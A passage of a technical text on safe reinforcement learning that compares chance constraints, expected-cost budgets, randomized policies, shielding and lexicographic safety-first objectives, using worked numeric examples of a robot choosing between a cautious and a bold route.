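$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb E_\pi[N]\;\le\;(T+1)\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(N\ge 1).$$

The left inequality is Boole's inequality from the warehouse example, also called the union bound. It guarantees that if the expected count is at most $\delta$, the violation probability is also at most $\delta$. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this to give learned policies a safety guarantee. Wachi and colleagues trace the same step to 2015 work in control theory by Ono and others. The right inequality gives a much weaker bound in the other direction, because a policy that meets the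 chance constraint can have an expected count as high as $\delta(T+1)$.

For runs of 100 steps and $\delta=0.1$, the two inequalities give a strict budget of 0.1 expected unsafe steps and a loose budget of 10. Every policy within the strict budget meets the chance constraint, and every policy that meets the chance constraint is within the loose budget.

| Policy | Violation probability | Expected count | Strict budget (0.1) | Chance constraint (0.1) | Loose budget (10) |
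|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unsafe step in 10% of runs | 0.1 | 0.1 | met | met | met |
| 20 unsafe steps in 5% of runs | 0.05 | 1 | exceeded | met | met |
| 100 unsafe steps in 10% of runs | 0.1 | 10 | exceeded | met | met |
| 5 unsafe steps in every run | 1 | 5 | exceeded | exceeded | met |

The policy in the second row violates the rule in 5% of runs, half the rate the chance constraint allows, but its expected violation count is ten times the strict budget. With bursts of 20 steps, it would meet that budget only if it violated the rule in at most 0.5% of runs. The policy in the last row stays well within the loose budget but violates the rule in every run.

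Only a budget of 0.1 or less guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.1, and only a budget of 10 or more admits every policy that meets the chance constraint, including the one in the third row. A budget between these values does neither. For example, a budget of 1 admits the second policy, but it also admits a policy with one unsafe step in every run, so a limit of 1 or more on the expected count guarantees nothing about the violation probability.

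The strict budget can also be impossible to meet even when some policy satisfies the chance constraint. This happens if the second policy is the safest one available. Paternain and colleagues give a sufficient condition for avoiding this problem, which is that some policy has a violation probability of at most $\delta/(T+1)$, here one run in a thousand. Even if all 100 steps of that run are unsafe, the expected number of unsafe steps per run is 0.1, which meets the strict budget.

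Some other limits sound similar to a chance constraint but differ from it. If the probability of being unsafe is capped at 0.1 for each step separately, and the steps are independent, a policy at that limit gets through 100 steps without a violation about three times in 100,000. Wachi and colleagues also describe a budget that every run must respect. With a limit of 10 unsafe steps per run, the policy with 5 unsafe steps in every run is acceptable and the one with 20 unsafe steps in 5% of runs isn't, whereas the chance constraint allows only the second.

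If the designer counts only the first unsafe step, as the first-violation penalty does, the expected count equals the probability of a violation, so the chance constraint is an expected-cost constraint with the same limit. Even so, a count of every unsafe step can be easier to learn from. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained their robots with a count because the chance constraint itself tended to stall learning.

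### What the strict budget costs in reward

Since the strict budget excludes some policies that meet the chance constraint, it can lower the best achievable task reward. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, bounds the loss. Write $R_{\text{strict}}$ and $R_{\text{chance}}$ for the best expected task rewards under the two constraints. Their Theorem 1 is

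$$R_{\text{strict}}\;\le\;R_{\text{chance}}\;\le\;R_{\text{strict}}+\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how fast the best reward rises when the designer loosens the strict budget slightly. Chen and colleagues express the budget as a fraction of steps, so $\lambda$ is measured in reward per unit of that fraction. For 100 steps and $\delta=0.1$, the largest possible loss of reward is $0.099\lambda$.

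Every policy that meets the chance constraint also fits within the loose budget, so $R_{\text{chance}}$ can't exceed the best reward under that budget. As the budget grows, the best reward rises more and more slowly, because the best policy uses a small budget where each unsafe step adds the most reward. A line with slope $\lambda$ that starts at the best reward under the strict budget therefore never falls below the best reward as the budget grows. Between the strict and the loose budget, the permitted fraction of unsafe steps grows from $\delta/(T+1)$ to $\delta$, an increase of $\delta T/(T+1)$. Multiplying this increase by $\lambda$ gives the bound.

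The theorem assumes that the learner can represent every policy. A neural network can only approximate them, which adds an error that shrinks as the network grows. The proof also requires the best reward to rise more and more slowly as the budget grows, and it cites a duality theorem by Paternain and colleagues for this. That theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly inside the budget. It was proved for endless discounted runs, which correspond to finite runs of random length. For runs of a fixed length, the state should also include the time step, because a memoryless policy without it can't always reproduce a mixture of two other policies.

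The robot with the cautious route (reward 6, no violations) and the bold route (reward 10, violation probability 0.05) shows how informative the bound is. With 100-step runs and $\delta=0.04$, the best policy under the chance constraint takes the bold route in 80% of runs and earns 9.2 on average. Under the strict budget of 0.04 expected unsafe steps, how often the robot can take the bold route depends on how long a violation lasts.

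| Unsafe steps per violation | Share of bold runs under the strict budget | $R_{\text{strict}}$ | Upper limit on $R_{\text{chance}}$ from the theorem | $R_{\text{chance}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9.2 | 326 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 4% | 6.16 | 22 | 9.2 |
| 99 | 0.8% | 6.03 | 9.23 | 9.2 |

In the middle row, the bold route has an expected count of $0.05\times 20=1$, so under the strict budget the robot can take it in only 4% of runs. Each expected unsafe step is worth 4 in reward, and the loose budget allows 3.96 more of them than the strict one, so the theorem's bound on the loss is 15.84, while the actual loss is 3.04. No policy can earn more than 10, so an upper limit of 22 isn't useful. In the top row, the strict budget doesn't reduce the reward, but the bound is largest. The bound is nearly exact only in the bottom row, where a violation takes up every step after the first. In the other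 two rows, the straight line keeps rising well past the point where the robot takes the bold route every time.

Chen and colleagues point out that the bound shrinks as $\delta$ approaches zero, unless the multiplier also grows. At $\delta=0$ the two constraints are the same, since an expected count of zero means no run has a violation. In the two-route example, the multiplier doesn't depend on $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small and positive, so the bound falls in proportion to $\delta$, as does the actual loss. With 20-step violations, lowering $\delta$ from 0.04 to 0.004 reduces the loss from 3.04 to 0.304.

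They also conclude that the chance constraint offers a better trade-off between reward and safety. That is true if safety means a low violation probability, which the chance constraint limits directly. The comparison also uses the same $\delta$ for both constraints. A designer who knew that violations last 20 steps could set the count budget at 0.8 and recover the 80% share of bold runs.

This adjustment can fail when there are more routes. Suppose a third route earns 9.5 and has a single unsafe step in half of all runs. Under the chance constraint at a level of 0.1, the robot can always take the bold route, for a reward of 10 and a violation probability of 0.05. Under the strict budget of 0.1, the robot does better with the third route, which gains 7 in reward over the cautious route per expected unsafe step, while the bold route gains 4. It takes the third route in 20% of runs and the cautious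 route otherwise. Its reward falls to 6.7 and its violation probability doubles to 0.1, but its expected number of unsafe steps falls from 1 to 0.1.

### Budgets on a discounted count

The union bound above gives every unsafe step the same weight. If the designer discounts the count, later unsafe steps weigh less and the guarantee weakens. Paternain and colleagues treat the case of an endless run. Each unsafe step up to a chosen time $T'$ adds at least $\gamma^{T'}$ to the discounted count, so an expected discounted count of at most $\delta\gamma^{T'}$ keeps the probability of a violation by time $T'$ at or below $\delta$. This guarantee doesn't cover later steps, and the limit on the expected count shrinks quickly as $T'$ grows. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit must be 0.037 to cover the first 100 steps and 0.0000044 to cover the first 1,000.

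Mestres and colleagues work with runs of fixed length and discount the allowance along with the count. Each step comes with an allowance of $\delta/(T+1)$, and the constraint is

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[s_t\text{ unsafe}]\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t.$$

Without discounting, this is the strict budget. With discounting, later unsafe steps count less, so a policy can be unsafe more often if it is unsafe late. For 100 steps, $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is about 0.063, while an unsafe last step adds only 0.37 to the discounted count. A policy that is unsafe only at the last step can therefore be unsafe in 17% of runs and still satisfy the constraint.

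That policy is the worst case. They prove that the violation probability is at most $\delta+\varepsilon(\gamma)$, where

$$\varepsilon(\gamma)=\delta\left(\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}-1\right)\;\le\;\frac{\delta\,T(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^{T}}.$$

In the example, the exact expression limits the violation probability to 0.171, and the simpler one on the right limits it to 0.234. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the exact limit to 0.105. But the correction grows rapidly with the length of the run. The paper's simulated humanoid robot takes 500 steps per episode. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit for runs of that length would be about 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

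The designer can restore the original guarantee by dividing the allowance per step by the average of $\gamma^{-k}$ in the formula. For 100 steps, this lowers the allowance from 0.001 to 0.00058 and the whole discounted budget from 0.063 to 0.037, which is exactly the budget from Paternain and colleagues' argument. The stricter constraint excludes even more policies with early violations.

The robots' training adds a safety margin to the cost. A step uses more of its allowance the closer it is to the edge of the safe region, from almost none deep inside to nearly all near the edge, and whatever is left can be used elsewhere. The margin can only raise the cost of a run, so the guarantee still holds, and it penalizes the policy for approaching the edge before it leaves the safe region.

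### Learning from the probability directly

A designer can also avoid the count and train on the probability. Many RL algorithms adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ by following a gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. Chen and colleagues attribute the popularity of cumulative costs partly to the lack of such a gradient for the probability of staying safe. They supply one. If the run starts in a safe state,

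$$\nabla_\theta\Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(N=0)=\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\mathbf 1[N=0]\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. After an episode with no violation, the learner can make all of that episode's actions more likely. An episode with a violation, even at the last step, adds nothing to the gradient estimate, so a learner whose initial policy is safe in 2% of runs learns nothing from the other 98%.

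A second version of the formula uses these failed runs. For each action taken before the first violation, it replaces the indicator with the probability of staying safe for the rest of the run, given the current state and action. A run that fails at step 60 can still affect the policy through its first 60 actions. The learner has to estimate this probability, typically with a second model called a critic. Chen and colleagues prove that the probabilities vary less from run to run than the indicator does. Their proof leaves out the gradient terms that the probabilities multiply, and they describe the lower variance of the full gradient estimate as an intuition.

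Once the state records whether a violation has happened, the formula is the standard policy gradient for a reward of 1 at the end of a run without violations. Mestres and colleagues derive a more general version from a likelihood-ratio identity published in 1990. It covers any bounded score of a whole run and lets the learner subtract a baseline from the score without changing the average gradient. In their chance constraint with $\delta=0.1$, the update makes the actions in a safe run more likely with weight 0.1 and the actions in a failed run less likely with weight 0.9, so the learner gets information from failed runs even without a critic.

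Their own algorithm aims to keep the policy within the constraint during training too. Let $V(\theta)$ be the violation probability minus $\delta$, so that a policy meets the chance constraint when $V(\theta)\le 0$. At each update, the algorithm picks the step $\xi$ closest to the one that would improve the task reward fastest, among all steps that satisfy

$$\alpha V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0,$$

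where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive settings. If the violation probability is far below its limit, the first term is very negative and leaves room for a large step in almost any direction. At the limit, only steps that reduce the violation probability remain, apart from standing still.

The learner estimates $V$ and its gradient from sampled runs, so the guarantee allows for estimation error. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most an amount that depends on the estimates' bias and sampling error. For a sampling error of 0.01 and a 99% chance that the guarantee holds through 1,000 updates, the formula requires about 209,000 runs per update just to estimate the violation probability at $\delta=0.1$. The requirement for the gradient also grows with the number of policy parameters. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their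 experiments don't meet these conditions.

### Tossing a coin between two routes

At a limit of 0.04, the two-route robot can't always take the bold route, whose violation probability is 0.05. If it must always make the same choice, it has to take the cautious route, for an expected reward of 6. If it may choose at random, it can take the bold route with probability $x$, which gives a violation probability of $0.05x$ and an expected reward of $6+4x$. The constraint allows $x$ up to 0.8, so the best policy takes the bold route in 80% of runs, for an expected reward of 9.2.

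Without a constraint, a finite model always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, because a mixture's expected reward can't exceed that of the best policy in it. With a constraint, the best policy may have to be a mixture. If we plot every policy as a point, with its violation probability on one axis and its expected reward on the other, the points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies, provided the model is finite and its state records violations and the time. The limit on the violation probability is a straight line through the polygon, and the best permitted point is usually where that line crosses an edge. A point on an edge is a mixture of the policies at its two ends, so a single constraint never requires mixing more than two deterministic policies.

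No penalty weight makes this mixture the only best policy. At a penalty of 80 per violation, the two routes score equally, so every mixture of them has the same score, including the one that is always bold. At any other penalty, one of the two routes beats every mixture. The learning algorithm of Chen and colleagues raises the penalty when violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. If it finds the best route for each penalty, it alternates between the two. A bold round exceeds the limit by 0.01 and a cautious round falls below it by 0.04, so the algorithm runs about four bold rounds for each cautious one. This is consistent with their theorem that the sequence of policies meets the chance constraint on average. However, training may stop on the bold policy, which doesn't meet the constraint.

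In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) build random mixing of actions into their method. Their example has two actions and a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost. The best policy picks each action half the time, so its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5, although one of the actions can lead to a path that costs more than 0.5. A conventional shield, which blocks unsafe actions, would miss this policy because it would never allow that action. A method that limits the cost of each run to 0.5 would miss it too. They conclude that finding the best policy requires reasoning about expectations.

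Their method, ProSh, tracks a risk budget as part of the state. The policy assigns a share of risk to each action, and the average over its possible choices must fit within the current budget. If it doesn't, the shield mixes in the action that it estimates to be safest. Applied to the two routes, with a cost of 1 for a violation and a budget of 0.04, a policy that always wants the bold route needs 0.05. The shield then mixes in the cautious route with probability

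$$\frac{0.05-0.04}{0.05-0}=0.2,$$

which is the optimal policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that shielded policies can match the best constrained reward when the environment is deterministic, up to an error that depends on the learned cost estimates. Their safety guarantee also holds in random environments, but again only on average and up to an error. If each cost estimate is within 0.001 of the true value, the expected cost can exceed its budget by as much as 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.99.

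Whether such a guarantee is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. After ProSh picks the bold route, the remaining budget is 0.05, which is more than the robot had at the start. Reapplying the limit of 0.04 at that point would mean cancelling the run, and cancelling every such run would leave only the cautious route, with a reward of 6. The people along the bold route also bear all of the risk.

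One defence of the mixture is that every probability already averages over things nobody knows in advance. The bold route's 0.05 might come from calm days with no danger and windy days with a lot, and few people would object to averaging over those. The robot's coin differs only in that the robot knows the result before it acts and could still choose otherwise. This makes no difference if the limit is a target for a whole fleet, where a thousand mixed runs lead to 40 violations on average, compared with 50 for a thousand bold runs. But if the limit is a promise about each run, or to each person near the robot, the mixture breaks it in the 80% of runs that take the bold route.

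A designer who wants that promise can require a deterministic policy, as Belzner and Wirsing (2021) do in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*. For the two routes at a limit of 0.04, this gives the cautious route, as would strict priority for safety. However, a deterministic policy can still average over chance events that the robot observes early in the run. If a traffic light sends the robot down the bold route 80% of the time and down the cautious route otherwise, the numbers are the same as with a coin.

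Belzner and Wirsing test a finished policy by counting runs with and without violations and computing how confident one can be that the satisfaction probability meets the requirement. With a uniform prior, 73 runs without a violation are enough for 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.96. If the policy tosses a coin to choose between bold and cautious behavior, this test pools both kinds of run and checks only their average satisfaction probability. To find out whether the policy meets the requirement whichever way the coin lands, the tester has to record each toss and test the bold runs separately.

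## Lexicographic orderings and the axioms behind them

Chance constraints and penalties both let a robot take some risk in exchange for task reward, but a lexicographic objective that puts safety first does not. With this objective, the robot with two routes would take the cautious one even if the bold route earned a million instead of 10. Such a strict priority satisfies three of the four standard axioms of rational preference and violates the fourth.

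### The continuity axiom

In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when a person who chooses between gambles acts as if to maximize the expected value of a single number. Their theory concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write $p\succsim q$ if lottery $p$ is at least as good as $q$, $p\succ q$ if it is strictly better, and $p\approx q$ if the two are equally good. The mixture $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q$ is the lottery that plays $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $q$ otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the axioms in this form:

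- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $p\succsim q$ or $q\succsim p$.
- Transitivity: if $p\succsim q$ and $q\succsim r$, then $p\succsim r$.
- Independence: for $0\le\alpha<1$, $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q\succsim\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r$ exactly when $q\succsim r$. Mixing the same lottery into both options doesn't change their order.
- Continuity: if $p\succsim q\succsim r$, then $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\approx q$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

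Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome has a numerical utility such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility.

The continuity axiom requires a tradeoff between safety and reward. Let $p$ be the bold route without a violation, $q$ the cautious route, and $r$ the bold route with a violation. If the designer prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, continuity requires some violation probability $x$ at which the bold and cautious routes are equally good. If the designer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ per violation, then $10-\lambda x=6$, so $x=4/\lambda$. The robot takes the bold route whenever the risk of a violation is below $x$, so for any fixed $\lambda$ it accepts a small enough risk. At the present risk of 0.05, it takes the bold route if $\lambda$ is below 80. If $\lambda$ is 10,000, $x$ is 0.0004 and the robot takes the cautious route,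 but it would switch to the bold route if better brakes cut the risk to 0.0003.

Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the other three axioms, expected utility still represents them without continuity, but the utility of an outcome may be a list of numbers. The better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility in the first entry where the two differ. The designer can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one without changing any preferences, since the later entry counts only when the earlier ones tie. Adding even a tiny multiple of a later entry to an earlier one can change the order.

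### Safety First

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues get exactly two from an axiom they call Safety First. It singles out a critically unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$ and requires, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes and every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\;\prec\;q.$$

A lottery with any chance of the disaster $o^\dagger$, however small, is worse than every safe lottery. This contradicts continuity, which requires that if $p$ and $q$ are safe and $p\succ q$, some mixture of $p$ and $o^\dagger$ is exactly as good as $q$. No such mixture exists, even if $p$ is the best safe outcome and $q$ the worst, because a mixture is worse than $q$ if it contains any $o^\dagger$ and better if it contains none. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity only for lotteries over safe outcomes.

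The axiom compares a risky lottery with a safe one, but independence extends it to two risky ones. Suppose the first avoids disaster with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gives $o^\dagger$, the second does so with a smaller probability $\beta$, and their safe parts are $p$ and $q$. Both contain $o^\dagger$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Independence lets us remove this common part, which leaves a comparison between

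$$p\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha}\,o^\dagger+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,q.$$

The first is safe and the second isn't, so the first is better. If $\alpha=\beta$, the designer only has to compare $p$ with $q$. The designer therefore compares the probabilities of safety first, and compares the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal.

In the resulting utility, a safe outcome $o$ has the value $(0,u'(o))$ and the unsafe one $(-1,0)$. A lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$ and has an average utility of $g$ over its safe outcomes gets

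$$(\alpha-1,\;\alpha g).$$

The first entry is the negative of the violation probability, which is also the expected value of the undiscounted first-violation penalty.

The second entry differs slightly from the usual lexicographic objective, which maximizes the expected return over all runs, including those with a violation. Suppose two policies both violate the rule in 10% of runs. Policy A earns 5 on safe runs and nothing on the others, while policy B earns 4 on safe runs and 20 on the others. The expected return is 4.5 for A and 5.6 for B, so the usual objective selects B, but only because of the rewards B earns on runs with violations. Safety First ignores those rewards and ranks A higher. However, like the satisfaction probability, the axiom gives a robot no reason to limit the damage after its first violation.

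### Penalty, constraint and priority compared

Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three approaches on a path-planning problem in which an agent has to reach a target. The cost is the length of the path, and the risk is the share of the path inside an unsafe region. The lexicographic solution goes around the region. In their illustration, the penalty gives a shorter path through the region, and a constraint gives either path, depending on the permitted risk.

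The table shows how much the results of the two-route model depend on the violation probabilities. Each column gives a different pair of probabilities for the two routes, while the rewards stay at 6 and 10.

| Method | Cautious 0, bold 0.05 | Cautious 0, bold 0.0001 | Cautious 0.01, bold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 50 | bold | bold | bold |
| Penalty, weight 90 | cautious | bold | bold |
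| Chance constraint, limit 0.04 | bold in 80% of runs | bold | bold in 75% of runs |
| Chance constraint, limit 0 | cautious | cautious | no solution |
| Lexicographic | cautious | cautious | cautious |

A chance constraint with a limit of zero gives the same choice as the lexicographic objective when some policy is perfectly safe. Otherwise the constrained problem has no solution, while the lexicographic objective can still select a safest policy here, as the last column shows.

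In the first column, a penalty of 90 also matches the lexicographic choice. This works in general for a finite set of policies in a known model. Let policy $\pi$ have expected return $R_\pi$ and violation probability $v_\pi$. Let $v^*$ be the smallest violation probability in the set, and $R^*$ the best return among the policies that achieve it. A riskier policy scores lower than the lexicographic choice if

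$$R_\pi-\lambda v_\pi<R^*-\lambda v^*,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \lambda>\frac{R_\pi-R^*}{v_\pi-v^*}.$$

A finite model has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the largest of these ratios is finite, and any positive weight above it makes every riskier policy suboptimal. The safest policies all receive the same penalty, so they rank by expected return, as in the lexicographic order. If $D$ is the difference between the highest and lowest expected return and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between $v^*$ and any larger violation probability, a weight above $D/\Delta$ is enough.

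The designer must know $\Delta$ to use this bound, and $\Delta$ can be tiny. With a reward difference of 4, the weight must exceed 80 if the gap is 0.05 and 4 million if the gap is one in a million. No single weight works for every model, because another model may have a smaller gap. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a scalar reward may suffice in a known and fixed environment. Their axioms describe preferences that the designer can state before knowing the environment.

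### Keeping only the safest actions

For a safety property, a planner can find the lexicographic optimum without weighting safety against reward. It removes every action that lowers the best achievable probability of safety, then maximizes reward over the actions that remain.

Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability of staying safe forever from state $s$ of the product MDP, with $V(s)=0$ once the run has violated the rule. For every action $a$,

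$$V(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P^{\otimes}(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

since otherwise taking $a$ and then behaving as safely as possible would beat the best probability. Call $a$ value-preserving if the two sides are equal. Suppose $V(s)=0.9$. An action that leads to perfect safety with probability 0.9 and to a violation otherwise preserves the value. So does one that leads for certain to another state with value 0.9. An action that leads with probability 0.9 to a state with value 0.95, and to a violation otherwise, gives 0.855, so the planner deletes it.

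A policy that takes a deleted action with positive probability can't be among the safest, because no later behaviour can recover the loss. Conversely, suppose $\pi$ takes only value-preserving actions. Then the expected value stays constant from step to step, and for every $n$

$$V(s_0)=\mathbb E_\pi[V(s_n)]\;\le\;\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{no violation by step }n).$$

The inequality holds because $V(s_n)$ is 0 after a violation and at most 1 before one. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side falls to the probability that $\pi$ never violates the rule. This probability is therefore at least $V(s_0)$, and by the definition of $V$ it can't exceed $V(s_0)$. So the policies that use only value-preserving actions are exactly the safest ones.

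In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove this equivalence by a longer route, showing that a run can't remain undecided forever between certain safety and violation. Their second objective is the long-run average reward on safe runs only. To compute it, they multiply each remaining transition probability by $V(s')/V(s)$, which turns it into the probability given that the run stays safe. The action that led to perfect safety with probability 0.9 now does so with probability $0.9\times1/0.9=1$. They conjecture that the same rescaling works for any measurable score of a run.

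After the pruning, the second step is an ordinary reward problem. For a discounted return in a finite model, it has a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy, so a lexicographic objective of this kind never requires the robot to choose between routes at random.

The value function also gives a penalty weight that is large enough for every policy, including those with memory or randomization. Let $\delta$ be the smallest loss in value from any deleted action, and let $D'$ be the largest possible difference between the discounted returns of two runs. If a policy takes a deleted action with probability $q$, its violation probability is at least $\delta q$ above the minimum, while its expected return is at most $D'q$ above that of the lexicographic optimum. With any weight above $D'/\delta$, the added penalty for taking deleted actions therefore exceeds any gain in return.

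But pruning does not improve safety when every policy is certain to fail eventually. Every action then preserves a value of 0, so the planner removes none of them and chooses by task reward alone. If policy B in the earlier example of certain failure earned slightly more than policy A, a planner that put safety strictly first would still select B, which fails after ten steps on average instead of a thousand. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the best probability is positive. Under Shakerinava and colleagues' utility, A and B both score $(-1,0)$ and are equally good. Adding a deadline, or using the number of safe steps as the first objective, avoids the problem.

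### Why the same method fails for goals

Suppose the first priority is to reach a charger, and a robot is next to it. The robot can drive onto the charger with certainty, so its value, the maximum probability of reaching the charger, is 1. Waiting preserves this value because the robot can still drive onto the charger later. A policy that waits forever therefore takes only value-preserving actions but never reaches the charger.

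The proof for safety breaks down at the inequality. If $V$ is now the best probability of reaching the charger, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{charger reached by step }n)\;\le\;\mathbb E_\pi[V(s_n)],$$

which bounds the robot's success from above and not from below. A safe robot has kept the rule at every step so far, whereas a robot that could still reach the charger has achieved nothing yet.

A second objective can lead a planner to postpone the first one forever. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which an opponent controls some of the moves. In one example, the player's first priority is to reach a target set and the second is to avoid a forbidden set. The player can take a gamble. With probability 0.5 it reaches a target state that is also forbidden. Otherwise it can no longer reach the target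 and has an even chance of avoiding the forbidden set. The gamble therefore achieves the first objective with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The player can instead go back to an earlier state, from which it will return to the same choice. Going back once doesn't reduce the probability of reaching the target, so a planner that pruned only the actions that are suboptimal for the first objective would keep this one. If the planner then maximized the second objective, it would go back every time, which gives probabilities of 0 and 1 because the player never reaches the target and never visits the forbidden set.

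Their remedy also requires the player to end up, with probability 1, either at a target or in a state from which it can no longer reach one. Under this condition, they prove that deterministic optimal policies exist for any ordered list of reachability and safety objectives, and that the player needs to remember only which objectives it has already satisfied or violated.

If the second objective is to arrive quickly, that alone removes the loops, because a robot that waits forever has an infinite travel time. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use this to find the fastest policy among those most likely to reach a target.

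### When no best policy exists

A reward for something other than arriving can work against arriving. Bozkurt and colleagues give a deterministic example with two states, the first of which earns a reward of 1 per step. The second earns no reward but has the label $b$, and the first priority is to see $b$ infinitely often. There is no safety rule. From the first state, the robot can stay or move to the second.

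At a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever earns 100 but never satisfies the task. Suppose instead that the robot leaves the first state with probability $v$ at each step. For any positive $v$ it leaves eventually, and the more patient it is, the more it earns. Before its first departure it collects, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\,(1-v)},$$

which is about 50 at $v=0.01$ and about 99 at $v=0.0001$. Policies that satisfy the task with certainty can come as close to 100 as the designer likes, but none of them reaches it. Whichever one the designer picks, a more patient one is better, so the lexicographic objective has no optimum.

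Bozkurt and colleagues therefore accept any policy that has the best possible probabilities of satisfying the safety rule and the task, and whose return is within a tolerance $\nu$ of the unattainable limit. Their learner chooses only among actions that preserve both probabilities. It usually takes the one with the best return, but with a small probability it picks one at random, so that it can't put off the task forever.

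Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state, as long as each entry of the utility has discount factors below 1. (Their discounts are matrices, and the condition applies to the diagonal.) The example above is consistent with this theorem because a satisfaction probability isn't discounted. If the designer discounted the visits to $b$, every step of delay would lower the first entry, and the robot would leave at once.

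However, the same condition excludes their own safety objective. The first entry of their utility is either 0 or $-1$ for any run. Adding a harmless event to the start of an unsafe run must leave it unsafe, with a score of $-1$, but a discount factor of 0.99 would change the score to $-0.99$. In their derivation, the discount on the safety entry must therefore be exactly 1 for every event that doesn't end the run, but the existence theorem requires it to be below 1.

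The pruning proof fills the gap when the first entry is safety. It shows that value-preserving actions are enough for safety even without discounting. After the pruning, the second entry is an ordinary discounted return, provided its own discount factors are below 1, so an optimum exists and is deterministic and memoryless, as in the theorem. The argument fails when the first entry is an undiscounted goal, because value-preserving actions aren't enough for it.

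Discounting the safety entry to meet the theorem's condition would be a poor alternative. In the earlier example of a late and an early failure, the discounted penalty favoured the policy that fails twice as often. If the safety entry had strict priority, the robot would choose that policy no matter how much more task reward the other one earned.

### The case against strict priority

A lexicographic order gives up any amount of reward for a negligible gain in safety, which is the most obvious objection to it. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) calls it too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large cost reduction. If the bold route had a reward of a million and failed once in a billion runs, the robot would still take the cautious route for a reward of 6. Few people follow such a rule. Someone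 who crosses a road to buy a newspaper, for example, accepts a small risk of death for a small benefit.

In many models the lower priorities also have no effect on what the agent does. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their objective with a small map on which a move from any coloured cell has a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one of these cells, going left and going right are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the higher reward. The two directions tie only because every hazard is exactly 0.1. If one move on the right-hand route had a hazard of 0.1001, the agent would go left whatever the reward. A delivery robot with this kind of objective would never leave its bay if moving always carried some risk and staying there carried none. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only settings in which the designer can't trade one objective for another, and that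 such settings may be uncommon.

Learning makes exact ties rarer still. If two routes both have a true violation probability of 0.01 and the robot tries each 10,000 times, the chance that it counts the same number of violations on both is only about 3%. Otherwise, one route looks safer by luck, and the robot picks it even if the other yields far more reward. The robot can also make the opposite error, treating two routes as tied because it has observed no violations on either, although one may have a violation probability of one in a million.

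Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present learning algorithms that provably converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and use them to impose safety constraints. The convergence guarantee applies only in the limit, so a designer who stops training earlier still has to decide which estimates count as equal. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* gives regret bounds, which measure how far a learner falls short of the best policy, for lexicographically ranked objectives.

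### Slack

The usual reply to both objections is to allow slack. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, define slack as how far a planner may fall short of the best value on a higher priority to do better on a lower one. Wray and colleagues build slack into a planning algorithm for semi-autonomous driving. With enough slack, the planner can again choose the million-reward route, and small estimation errors no longer determine the choice.

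The designer has to say what the slack applies to. Treating any two policies as tied when their safety differs by less than the slack leads to a cycle. Let the slack be 0.03 and take three policies:

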